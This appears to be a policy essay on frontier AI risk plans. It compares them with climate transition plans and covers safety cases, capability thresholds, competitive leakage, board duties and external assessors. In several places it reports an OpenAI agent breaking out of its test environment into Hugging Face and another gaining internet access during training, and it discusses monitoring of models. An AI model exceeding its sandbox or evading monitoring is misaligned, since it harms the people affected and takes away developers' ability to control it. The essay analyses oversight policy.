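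This is the best evidence so far that a conditional commitment can change what a developer does, but it is only one case. OpenAI also had another reason to stop, because one of its models had broken into Hugging Face the month before. The pause was also partial. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping altogether, and that Anthropic said its safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require such a pause.

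Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI had no monitoring on the model that escaped in the Hugging Face break-in because, according to its chief scientist, the company had underestimated what the model could do. This was not necessarily a failed threshold test, but it likewise left the company without a safeguard when it needed one.

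OpenAI paused again from 20 September to 1 October, this time halting training and evaluation of its most capable models after an agent in training got limited internet access. This pause was triggered by an incident rather than a capability score. A promise to stop after an incident and find the cause can work without tests that predict what a model can do, but only if someone notices the incident and the first one is survivable.

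During that pause, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be safety cases, which aviation and nuclear power use to argue from evidence that a system is safe enough. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepts that they will be hard to make as rigorous for AI as they are in those industries.

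OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, divides a model's life into research, use by staff, and public release. A model and its safeguards have to pass a safety review before the model moves to the next stage, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report. If the evidence is insufficient, OpenAI may stop training or withhold the release. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees these decisions.

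A safety case requires Halvard to make a convincing argument for going ahead before it does so, whereas a conditional commitment lets it go ahead unless a test finds a dangerous capability. But if the argument rests only on test results, a test that misses 10% of threshold crossings will still miss 10% of them. A safety case improves on a conditional commitment when it relies on safeguards that would work even if the model were more capable than the tests suggest.

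### No common unit of risk

Climate plans can set targets in tonnes because a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whoever emits it. AI developers have no such unit. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested something close to one when he proposed common limits that developers would not cross until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone. The limits would rest partly on perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so better models score lower. He expected further transformative capabilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.7.

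Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that the companies' raw figures are not comparable. Models read text in fragments called tokens, and Anthropic's models use more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, each with a total error of 700. The first splits the passage into 1,000 tokens, so its error is 0.7 per token. The second splits it into 1,250, so its error is 0.56 per token, and it appears to have passed a limit that the first has only just reached. Companies could correct for this, for example by measuring error per word.

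Other faults are harder to correct. In his reply, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), calls the measure an excellent research tool but notes that it does not capture reinforcement learning, which comes after the initial training on text. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, had roughly the same score for predicting text but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of overall capability. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news report, explains that a third model, GPT-4.5, predicted text better than o3 but scored only 137 for capability, so a limit based on text prediction would have stopped the weaker model first. It adds that Kaplan thinks companies could make the text-prediction score look worse without weakening the model, and that a limit might push them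 towards reinforcement learning, where he sees a greater risk of models departing from human intentions.

The best reply is that regulators do not need a perfect unit of capability. Kaplan would track several measures, including a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. Bommasani and colleagues call thresholds imperfect but often necessary, and advise lawmakers to make sure they can replace the metric as well as the threshold value.

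That reply works for deciding when safeguards are due. It does not give Halvard a quantity to reduce over time, because the thresholds are based on what a model can do, and Halvard's customers pay for models that can do more. Halvard could reduce the risk that remains after safeguards, but there is no agreed way to measure that risk.

### No equivalent of a carbon budget

Warming depends mainly on the total carbon dioxide that people have emitted. Scientists can therefore estimate how much more the world can emit within a given temperature limit, and draw pathways that stay within that budget. These pathways show that total emissions have to fall, and roughly how fast, but the Dutch judges found that they do not settle one company's share.

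AI has no comparable calculation. Nobody knows how many models above a threshold the world can tolerate, or for how long. Anthropic says it cannot yet say in detail, ahead of time, which tests it will use to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, or which safeguards that model would then need.

Lawmakers could instead choose an acceptable level of risk, such as a 1-in-10,000 chance of catastrophe per developer per year. That would be a political decision, as the 1.5 °C limit was. Compliance would be hard to check, because Halvard's experts might put its risk at 1 in 100,000 and outside experts at 1 in 1,000, and a decade without a catastrophe would not show who was right. A risk limit would therefore be a poor basis for fines, but it could still be used to make Halvard publish an estimate and defend its reasoning.

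### Harm from a single event

If a company exceeds its emission target by a million tonnes in 2030, it can emit a million tonnes less than its target in 2031, and the climate will be in nearly the same state. An AI developer that releases a model that helps someone start a pandemic cannot make up for it by being very careful with the next model. A target for average safety over several years makes little sense when one failure can cause most of the harm, so each model has to meet the standard.

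However, the probability of a catastrophe does accumulate across releases. If each release has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing one, 50 releases have about a 5% chance of causing at least one. In principle, a company could therefore have a risk budget, the closest AI equivalent to a carbon budget, and a developer with many releases would have to make each of them safer. But a risk budget has the same problem as the risk limit, because someone has to estimate the probability for each release.

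### Months instead of decades

Article 22 would have required targets at five-year intervals, but an AI developer's target for 2035 would be close to meaningless because AI policies change too quickly. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026. In August, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its framework, which dated mostly from December 2023, because it no longer suited the systems the company was building.

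Fast change is a reason to plan over shorter periods, though companies still need plans because safeguards take time to build. If Halvard expects a model to reach capability C in six months and the filters need nine months of work, it should have started three months ago. A conditional commitment alone applies only when the model is finished, so it sets no deadline for starting that work. If the filters aren't ready by then, Halvard has to choose between holding back a valuable product and rewriting its commitment. With a dated work plan, Halvard would see the problem while it still had time to hire more people.

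### Secrecy that protects security

Some secrecy in AI plans protects the public, which is rarely true of climate plans. A full description of Halvard's filters could help someone get around them, and details of its computer security could help a thief steal the model. Publishing Varden's emissions creates no similar risk.

The usual way to protect sensitive details is to show the full plan to a few people who can keep it confidential. Anthropic may redact its public Risk Reports for legal, commercial, safety or privacy reasons, but it must disclose that each redaction exists. At least 200 employees see the full version. If the report covers a model that has crossed the AI research threshold and the public version omits information essential to judging the risk, an outside reviewer must also see nearly everything. The reviewer then comments publicly on the company's reasoning and on whether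 the redactions are justified. Similarly, supervisors assess EU banks' climate plans, which the public may never see.

In Britain, published emissions figures seem to have worked partly because investors and competitors could compare them. Keeping the most important parts of an AI plan confidential solves the security problem but largely removes that pressure, so much more depends on how competent and independent the reviewer is. Developers can also cite security to withhold information for commercial reasons, so someone else has to check the redactions.

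### A benefit tied to the hazard

An electric furnace can give most steel customers what they need with far lower emissions, so Varden can in principle reduce the hazard and keep the product. OpenAI says that Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them. Companies defending their networks and criminals would both pay for almost exactly that ability.

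An AI developer is more like an oil company than a steelmaker, because the hazard comes from using the product. But unlike an oil company, it can control how customers use the product. OpenAI offers stronger cyber and biology capabilities only to vetted defenders and researchers, and Anthropic exempts some trusted users from its filters. Such controls can separate much of the benefit from the harm as long as they work, but they fail completely if someone steals the model or the developer publishes its weights.

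### Where AI is the easier case

There are so few frontier developers that a law's effect is hard to measure, and a standard based on industry practice may reflect the habits of three or four firms. But a regulator could read every plan closely and question the people who wrote it, which no authority could have done for thousands of climate plans.

Halvard can also stop before most of the harm becomes possible. It can keep a finished model on its own computers until the filters are ready, whereas Varden's furnaces emit every day while it builds their replacements. Delay costs money, but company frameworks commonly include conditions for halting development, according to METR.

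This advantage is smaller than it seemed a few years ago. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during internal testing, so safeguards that are due only by deployment can come too late. Some have to be ready before training or testing starts.

AI safeguards are also quicker to install than steel furnaces. Varden could not replace a furnace in weeks, however much it spent. OpenAI made its new monitoring compulsory for its most capable training runs within weeks of the break-in, even though the monitoring is expensive. Constantin reports that it adds roughly 20% to the computing needed.

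### Which parts of a climate plan transfer to AI

Deadlines for work on safeguards are the part of climate plans that transfers best to AI plans, because they apply before a capability threshold triggers any conditional commitment. Halvard could promise that by March it will have hired a team to attack its filters, and that by June the team will have spent 500 hours trying and failing to break them. If it has hired nobody by April, its board and any regulator will know that it is late, whatever the results of its capability tests. The goals need to describe results where possible, because a promise to "launch a project" is easy to keep and reveals little about safety.

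AI risk plans can also adopt the funding requirement from climate transition plans. If monitoring adds 20% to computing costs, a $500 million training run needs another $100 million. Regulators can check whether the developer has budgeted that money without agreeing on how likely a catastrophe is.

The board's role matters too, because deciding whether to delay a model means weighing safety against revenue, and the managers who make that decision are usually under pressure to launch. Anthropic already requires its board to approve changes to its Responsible Scaling Policy. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must also both approve a Risk Report if the decision to proceed relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models are also dangerous. A law could require similar approvals without setting any safety level.

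A schedule of declining targets, like those set for emissions, does not transfer to catastrophic AI risk. A law could order Halvard to reduce its catastrophic risk by 45% by 2030, but Halvard would have to estimate both the starting figure and the result. It could report a reduction every year by changing its assumptions, and outsiders would have no measurement to check the report against. The law would still need a conditional rule for the decision to release a model, backed by tests that someone other than the developer has tried to prove wrong.

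## Whether plan duties drive activity to other firms or countries

If a plan duty makes Varden Steel replace its furnaces but doesn't cover a foreign competitor, customers may buy the competitor's steel, and the emissions will move to the competitor instead of disappearing. Something similar could happen if Halvard AI has to delay a model and a rival outside the law does not. Economists call this leakage and have studied it mainly for carbon prices.

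### Leakage from carbon prices

The UK government's *Carbon leakage prospects under Phase III of the EU ETS and beyond* defines the leakage rate as the rise in emissions outside the regulated region divided by the fall inside it. Suppose a carbon price makes Varden produce less steel, cutting its emissions by 1 million tonnes, and the foreign steelmakers that take over its orders emit 270,000 tonnes more. The leakage rate is then 27%, and world emissions fall by 730,000 tonnes.

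That is also the average forecast in *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems*, a review by Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola (2026). These systems require companies to hold a permit for every tonne they emit. The average covers 25 modelling studies, whose forecasts range from −8% to 90%. A negative rate means that emissions also fall outside the region, for instance because foreign firms adopt cleaner technology. Forecasts are almost 5 percentage points lower for every extra 10 percentage points of global emissions covered. In one model, leakage through lost competitiveness drops from 28% to 3% if China joins the EU's efforts.

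Studies of observed effects find much less shifting of activity. Chen and colleagues pooled three studies of international trade and found no statistically significant effect. Most research of this kind covers the early phases of the EU system. Chen and colleagues also found no significant overall shift of emissions between a company's own subsidiaries, although some firms in China's pilot schemes did shift them. However, four studies of investment together show that companies invested more outside the regulated areas, especially in industries that trade heavily or can move easily.

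Forecasts and results differ partly because the EU gave free permits to exposed industries. If Varden emits 10 million tonnes a year at a price of €80 a tonne but gets 9 million permits free, it pays €80 million instead of €800 million. Many of the studies also conclude that recessions, demand and electricity prices affected trade more than the carbon price did.

The methods also measure different things. Models estimate leakage across a whole economy, which data on individual firms cannot show. But the models often assume that capital stays where it is, so they miss shifts in investment. A steelmaker rarely abandons a working furnace and is more likely to build the next one abroad, so trade figures may show little leakage for years after companies have decided to move production abroad.

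The EU is now replacing free permits with a border charge, which makes importers of steel, cement and some other goods pay for the carbon released in producing them. In the models that Chen and colleagues reviewed, border charges lower the leakage rate by about 8 percentage points, which would reduce a rate of 27% to 19%. The EU's charge has applied only since January 2026, so it is too early to tell whether the models are right.

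### What a plan duty costs by comparison

A plan duty costs much less than a carbon price unless the company has to carry out the plan. The table uses invented figures for Varden, which makes five million tonnes of steel a year.

| Obligation | Cost per year | Cost per tonne of steel |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon price of €80, no free permits | €800 million | €160 |
| The same price with 90% free permits | €80 million | €16 |
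| Writing and updating a plan | €1 million | €0.20 |
| Carrying out the plan (a €500 million loss over 20 years) | €25 million | €5 |

If steel sells for €600 a tonne, no customer will switch suppliers over an extra €0.20 a tonne, and an extra €5 would matter only when competing suppliers' prices are close. A more ambitious plan could cost much more.

Moving a furnace abroad would not have released Varden from Article 22 either, because the duty applied to companies rather than factories and covered their emissions in other countries. Foreign companies with large EU sales needed plans too. But Varden could have sold a furnace to a company too small for the law to cover. Varden's emissions would have fallen, but the buyer would have kept burning coal, so the leakage rate would have been 100%.

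This gives little support to the competitiveness argument for the Omnibus directive, at least against requiring companies to write and publish a plan. If a carbon price had no clear effect on trade, a document that costs a few cents per tonne is unlikely to have one. The argument is stronger against the duty to put plans into effect, because it could have influenced where companies build their next plants. Free permits may also have hidden the effect of the carbon price, and Article 22 offered companies no similar relief. But the Council's compromise had already dropped the words "put into effect" and weakened the rest, so fear of leakage can't explain why the EU deleted what was left.

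### A game with two developers

There are no comparable studies of leakage in AI, but a simple game with invented figures shows how it could arise. Halvard and a rival, Tessel, each earn $1,000 million a year if neither uses safeguards. Safeguards cost a developer $100 million, which is what monitoring a $500 million training run would cost at the 20% overhead that Constantin reports. If only one developer uses safeguards, it also loses $200 million of business to the other, because its models come out later and refuse more requests.

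| Profit in $ million | Tessel uses safeguards | Tessel goes without |
|---|---|---|
| Halvard uses safeguards | 900 each | Halvard 700, Tessel 1,200 |
| Halvard goes without | Halvard 1,200, Tessel 700 | 1,000 each |

Whatever Tessel does, Halvard earns $300 million more by going without. Tessel is in the same position, so neither uses safeguards.

A law that makes both companies take the precautions removes the $200 million loss, because neither can win customers by being less careful. Each company still pays the $100 million cost and earns $900 million instead of $1,000 million, so on these figures both would lobby against the law.

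The two companies might support the law if operating without safeguards also hurt them. Suppose each developer without safeguards creates a risk of accidents that costs each company an average of $75 million. If neither uses safeguards, each earns $850 million, less than the $900 million it would earn under the law. But if only Tessel uses safeguards, Halvard earns $1,125 million. A company in this position can sincerely want a law that requires safeguards of both companies and still refuse to adopt them alone.

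Breaking the rule must also be unprofitable. In the first version of the game, a player that breaks the rule gains $300 million, 300 times the maximum penalty for one violation of California's SB 53.

To keep developers with stronger safeguards from losing business, the rule also has to set a common minimum for the safeguards themselves, not just require a plan. SB 53 lets developers choose their own safeguards, so Halvard could promise 500 hours of testing and Tessel 50, and Halvard would still lose business.

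If a third developer outside the law takes $150 million of business from each of the other two, those two earn $750 million each. The law still stops them from undercutting each other, but much of the loss it was meant to remove has returned.

But lost business is a poor measure of the danger. If Halvard blocks requests about pathogens, nearly all its customers will stay, but the few who want to make a pathogen will look for a model without filters. An outside model capable enough to help them could cancel most of the benefit, and Halvard's filters would only have delayed the danger until that model appeared. By contrast, if Halvard prevents an accident, such as its own agents escaping, it removes that danger whatever the third developer does.

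### Clauses about competitors

Under its April 2025 framework, OpenAI "may adjust" its requirements if another frontier developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards". It would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and determine that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reports that the clause drew criticism. OpenAI still linked to this version on 1 September 2026, although it had already announced a rewrite.

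Anthropic has promised to keep some safeguards whatever its competitors do. According to GovAI, it will keep at least its "ASL-3" protections, which include filters, on models that reach its chemical and biological weapons thresholds. It only recommends other measures, which are meant for the whole industry. For example, it says developers whose models reach certain thresholds should make a convincing case that they are not adding much to the risk of catastrophe. Anthropic promises to promote these recommendations but has not committed to following them if other developers don't.

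In principle, a clause like OpenAI's could discourage carelessness, because a rival that drops its safeguards knows that others may follow. The game suggests that this deterrent is weak. In the version with accident costs, Tessel gains $225 million a year by dropping its safeguards while Halvard keeps its own. Once Halvard drops its safeguards too, Tessel earns $50 million a year less than if both had stayed careful. If Halvard takes a year to respond, Tessel's first-year gain covers its later losses for another four and a half years, which is a long time in AI.

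Such a clause could also weaken a legal duty to follow a framework. If Halvard's framework contained one, Halvard could lower its safeguards after a rival's release and still meet SB 53's requirement to follow its framework. The clause would not exempt a company from safeguards that the statute itself required.

### Market access and Chinese open-weight models

A law can reach foreign developers by regulating the models offered in a market, regardless of where they were built. The EU's AI Act does this, and CSIS notes that developers have to control more risks if they market a model in the EU than if they operate only in the United States. In the game, a third developer that earns $400 million in the EU would spend $100 million on safeguards to stay there, but it would leave if it earned only $50 million.

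Chinese open-weight models are the hardest case. Their developers publish the weights, so anyone can download, run and alter the models. European authorities could fine a company that offers such a model illegally, and many businesses would then avoid the model. But nobody can recall downloaded copies, and users can remove their safeguards. Distance also offers little protection, because someone could use a model in one country to make a pathogen that spreads to another.

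Electricity may be a better guide to this problem than steel, though this is an inference. Electricity crosses borders easily, and a downloaded AI model does so even more easily. One of the models that Chen and colleagues reviewed put leakage from California's carbon market at 45%, and power from neighbouring states was the main source.

Lawmakers have found it hard to write rules for small, cheap models. CSIS reports that an earlier version of New York's law covered "distilled" models, which learn from the output of larger ones. It links this provision to concern over R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. Legislators later removed the provision, possibly because it would have missed equally capable small models made with another technique. The EU's AI Office has more flexibility because it can designate a dangerous model that falls below the computing threshold.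 Designation brings the model within the law but doesn't affect copies already in use.

### Whether converging rules level the field

State, EU and proposed federal rules are growing more similar, which CSIS attributes more to the same companies, academics and campaign groups taking part in each process than to European influence.

The rules still differ in scope. In May 2026, public estimates put only three models above California's computing threshold and about fifteen more between that and the EU's lower one. These estimates are uncertain because companies often keep their training figures secret. For developers that sell in both markets, the difference mostly means also having to meet the stricter rules.

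A bigger problem is that the American state laws require every large developer to write a framework, which costs little, but let each decide how much to spend on safeguards. CSIS calls the measures with the widest support a minimum common denominator, and finds that the most burdensome state proposals failed while those that mirrored industry practice became law. The EU code's "state-of-the-art" standard comes closer to setting a common minimum for safeguards, but only for developers that want to sell in Europe.

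### Acting first or waiting

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that a careful company can start a "Race to the Top" by acting first. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, asks recruits who chose the company because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He admits that this works best for the leading company, and that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field. The theory also suits his own interests, since Anthropic is a leading company.

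There is some evidence that AI firms copy their rivals' safety practices. In September 2026 Anthropic promised to give independent evaluators the kind of access its employees have. A day later OpenAI's Sam Altman said that his company would do the same, according to *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). But this practice is easy to copy, because desks and laptops for a few evaluators cost far less than delaying a model.

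Anthropic's own policy includes an argument for waiting, a warning quoted by PC Gamer that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, proposed shared safety standards. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) summarises OpenAI's argument that a company holding back alone can lose ground, and adds that OpenAI described its own pause as putting it at a competitive disadvantage. Some critics, including Leavy (2026) in the opinion piece *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, apply the same reasoning to countries.

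Every company can give the same reason for waiting. Competitors could agree to move together, but antitrust law limits such agreements. Amodei wants the American government to grant a narrow waiver for safety talks. The EU stopped granting individual exemptions in 2004, and Constantin reports that the EU's only informal safe harbour for standards agreed between competitors covers sustainability. European steelmakers may therefore find it easier to agree on a climate standard than AI developers would to agree on a safety standard. Rubio-Licht (2026) reports in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI are nevertheless discussing an industry body to test advanced models before release. A statute largely avoids the antitrust problem because companies then obey the government instead of making a deal with each other.

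Whether to act first also depends on the safeguard. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) commits Anthropic to admitting evaluators unilaterally but leaves limits on the speed of progress to coordination between companies and governments. That division fits the game, because a company can go first when a precaution loses it little business, while a long delay probably needs a common rule. Governments have less reason to wait for China before requiring precautions against accidents. Tighter controls in OpenAI's own test environment could have prevented the Hugging Face break-in regardless of what Chinese developers were doing.

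## What a frontier AI risk plan duty could contain

California requires large AI developers to follow a safety framework but lets them choose the safeguards, so a careful company can still lose business to a careless one. To prevent that, a plan duty needs a standard that developers do not write, and someone to apply it. Most of the needed clauses already exist in state laws, company policies, federal proposals or banking rules.

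People who propose AI oversight usually borrow from other industries. Amodei compares outside evaluators at AI companies with the supervisors who work inside banks. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), a critique of a federal blueprint OpenAI published in June, compares private AI assessors with the firms that vet cloud services for the US government. Direct comparisons with climate transition plans seem scarce, so applying the record of those plans to these clauses is an inference.

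### Companies and models covered

A law could keep California's two tests, 10²⁶ computing operations and $500 million in revenue. The revenue test spares start-ups the cost of a plan, even if their models are dangerous. Khan warns that audits and evaluations act as a tollbooth for companies entering the frontier tier, so the effect on competition depends partly on who pays. A $5 million review would cost Halvard 0.05% of its $10 billion revenue, but a start-up that earns $10 million would lose half its revenue. If a levy proportional to revenue funded the reviews, the law could cover both companies.

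Computing thresholds also go out of date. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, wants any federal law to let an agency change which developers and models the law covers. Companies would object that they could not predict their obligations. American agencies normally have to consult the public and give reasons before changing a binding rule, which partly addresses that objection but takes time.

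The duty should also apply during training. Apollo Research, which tests models for hidden misbehaviour, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier.

### A goal to replace 1.5 °C

| Goal | What Halvard would have to do | Main difficulty |
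|---|---|---|
| Risk tolerance | Keep the yearly chance of a catastrophe below 1 in 10,000 | Experts may disagree about the estimate by a factor of ten or more |
| Outcomes to prevent | Ensure that its models never contribute to a listed disaster | No developer can guarantee this, and a breach may appear only after the harm |
| Reasonable measures | Take the precautions that a careful developer would take | Someone has to decide what "careful" means |

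American nuclear regulators use a benchmark of a 1 in 10,000 chance of severe core damage per reactor per year. They can estimate a reactor's risk from the failure rates of its pumps and valves, but AI developers have no comparable data.

According to ARI, the bill New York's legislature passed in 2025 required reasonable safety protocols and prohibited developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable catastrophic risk. The 2026 amendment replaced that text with language close to California's SB 53. ARI points out that SB 53 does not require developers to mitigate a substantial catastrophic risk, even if they find one in a model already in use.

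The most workable clause would list the outcomes, require reasonable measures against them, and make the developer publish its risk estimate without making it a legal limit. Developers could fairly complain that "reasonable" gives them little guidance in advance. A regulator could provide guidance, but that could take years. According to Khan, Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks in 2022, and four years later there was still no settled definition of a reportable incident.

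### Thresholds and the safeguards due at each

California lets developers set their own capability thresholds. OpenAI's blueprint would have the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) work with developers on ways to measure some of the risks. Khan objects that whoever defines the benchmark also defines what counts as dangerous, and proposes that the public body publish the methods, have others validate them, and keep the final say. ARI would go further and let agencies set minimum safety measures based on the best industry practice.

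Even a well-informed reviewer can disagree with a developer about whether a model has crossed a threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

A plan duty therefore needs a rule for disputes. The rule could put the burden of proof on the developer, as Anthropic's policy does, and let the reviewer decide whether the developer has met it. This would delay some harmless models, which is easier to justify for pathogen risks than for a threshold that Anthropic itself finds difficult to apply.

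### Dated work, money and the board

Every plan should include a schedule of safety work that starts before a model reaches a threshold, with the staff, computing power and money each task needs. Spending is easier to check than quality, so the schedule should set target results as well as budgets. For example, Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). An accountant could confirm that they had spent the money, but not that the evaluations were good.

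A law could require the plan to describe the board's role, as Article 22 did, or require the board to approve the plan and any decision to proceed past a threshold. It could also require the chief executive to certify the plan personally, as American law has required for company accounts since 2002. Personal liability would make executives take the plan seriously, but it would also give them a reason to prefer vague promises.

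Directors also depend on managers for information. In one of OpenAI's new outside assessments, the full findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. A law could require the same for every review, so that directors see the findings before managers edit them.

### Updates and the duty to carry out the plan

Yearly updates are too infrequent for AI but still useful, because they reveal gradual decline in areas such as staffing. The law could also require updates when a model reaches a warning level, when a developer starts a much larger training run, and after a serious incident.

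The duty could let developers strengthen a plan immediately but make them wait 30 days for the reviewer's decision before weakening it. This would close the gap in SB 53 that lets a developer drop a commitment quickly by publishing a new policy. It would also make developers more reluctant to make commitments they might later want to drop, so the law would have to set minimum contents for plans.

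*Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) uses xAI as an example of what happens without minimum standards. The developer complies with SB 53 by publishing a framework that describes its safeguards in cursory and general terms. The draft Great American AI Act would let the Commerce Department set the "form, manner, and minimum quality" of frameworks. To leave developers some flexibility, the department could require each framework to name a test and a pass mark but let the developer choose both.

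In carrying out the plan, the developer could then have an obligation of result for actions within its control, such as 500 hours of testing, and an obligation of means for outcomes, such as preventing every escape. De Jong's reading of Article 22 would have split Varden Steel's obligations similarly.

### Public and confidential versions

OpenAI's blueprint would let developers redact security details, trade secrets and proprietary information. Khan thinks these categories could cover almost anything. The proposed remedy would specify what a report must contain, require developers to file an unredacted copy with a regulator, and have someone rule on disputed redactions.

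The need for such a ruling is already clear. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose that the redactions existed. Anthropic's reason may well be sound, since publishing research methods could speed up a race. But readers have to trust METR's conclusions without seeing most of that evidence.

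Filing the full version with a regulator solves part of this problem but makes the regulator's files a target for spies. Developers could keep the most sensitive material on their own premises, where officials would read it.

### Adequacy review and bank living wills

Banking offers a useful precedent for regulators who judge plans, though applying it to AI is an inference. After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress required the largest banks to write resolution plans, or "living wills", explaining how they could go through bankruptcy quickly without endangering the rest of the financial system. Like conditional commitments in AI, these plans set out what will happen if the company reaches a dangerous point.

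Two agencies review the plans: the Federal Reserve, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits. If both find a plan not credible, the consequences escalate:

1. The bank has to correct the deficiencies by a deadline, normally 90 days.
2. If it fails, the agencies can impose stricter capital or liquidity requirements, or restrict its growth and activities.
3. If it still has not fixed the plan two years after that, they can order it to sell parts of its business.

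The largest banks filed their first plans in 2012. In August 2014 the FDIC found 11 banks' plans not credible, but the Federal Reserve did not join the formal finding, so the penalties were unavailable. In April 2016 both agencies rejected the plans of Bank of America, Bank of New York Mellon, JPMorgan Chase, State Street and Wells Fargo.

Four of the five had corrected their plans by December. Wells Fargo had not, so the agencies barred it from setting up international banking entities or acquiring non-bank subsidiaries. They lifted the restrictions in April 2017 after accepting a revised plan.

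This is good evidence that regulators can reject a powerful company's plan and get a better one. The law did not define "credible", and the agencies worked out what it meant through several rounds of letters and guidance. An AI regulator could also start with a fairly general standard, but it could not take more than four years to impose its first restriction. It would also be better for one agency to decide, because disagreement between two left the 2014 findings without legal force.

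Rewriting a plan does not guarantee readiness for a crisis. In March 2023 the Swiss authorities had prepared a resolution of the bank Credit Suisse, but they arranged a takeover by UBS instead. Bank regulators can at least study earlier bank failures, while an AI regulator would have to judge plans for some disasters that have never happened.

### Regulators, licensed auditors and embedded assessors

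Government officials can have legal powers that no private reviewer has. Khan also argues that governments usually turn to private assessors when there are too many companies to inspect directly, but there are only about five frontier developers. A government team might be faster to set up and easier to keep independent. The main problem would be hiring, because most of the experts work for the developers, which pay more. Officials who hope to return to those companies may go easy on them, so the law would need rules on conflicts of interest and waiting periods.

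Private auditors could add staff faster, but Bullock expects those under the Illinois law to compete to cause developers the least trouble, because developers pay them. The federal draft's licensing system would help with that. The draft would penalize a developer for failing to hire an auditor or share records, but Bullock finds no clear penalty for one whose safeguards the auditor judges inadequate, so developers may be able to ignore the auditor's advice.

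Embedded assessors work inside the company for long periods, so they can see training, internal tests and staff decisions that an auditor reading the finished documents would miss. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that the company had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". It also says evaluators need expertise and independence, and should not own shares in the company they assess. The team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on its equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can require some redactions but cannot veto the team's conclusions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026).

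OpenAI followed on 16 November with OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Their access is narrower:

- Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will investigate whether models try to undermine their developers' control. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes a condition on interviews. Apollo cannot publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.
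- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has six weeks to examine OpenAI's own alignment tests. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* discloses that OpenAI approves the staff it sends, decides on requests for more access, and bars it from publishing results about internal-only models. Transluce accepts no payment, and it says the access is not comparable to an employee's.

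In September Altman had promised "employee-like access". NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, as saying that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal messages and only two seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but thinks the pilot falls well short of Altman's promise, and he seems right on both points. The ban on publishing results about internal models is especially awkward because the Hugging Face break-in happened during internal testing.

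Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that even METR's deeper access is no real check because METR has too few people, its staff have social ties to AI companies, and Anthropic can withdraw the access at any time. METR's public disagreement over the warning threshold suggests that it is more independent than Gyges allows. But Anthropic could still withdraw the access, and only a law or a binding contract could prevent that.

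Funding the evaluator raises a similar problem. According to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026), Anthropic pays Accenture to evaluate it but says pooled or government funding would be better.

| | Government regulator | Licensed auditor | Embedded assessor in a voluntary pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the reviewer | The law | Usually the developer | The developer |
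| What the reviewer can see | Whatever the law allows | Records and staff needed for the audit | Training and internal use, within agreed limits |
| What follows a bad finding | Orders, restrictions or fines | A report, and a penalty only if the law adds one | A report, often with redactions |
| Main weakness | Too few experts | Leniency towards a paying client | The developer can end the access |

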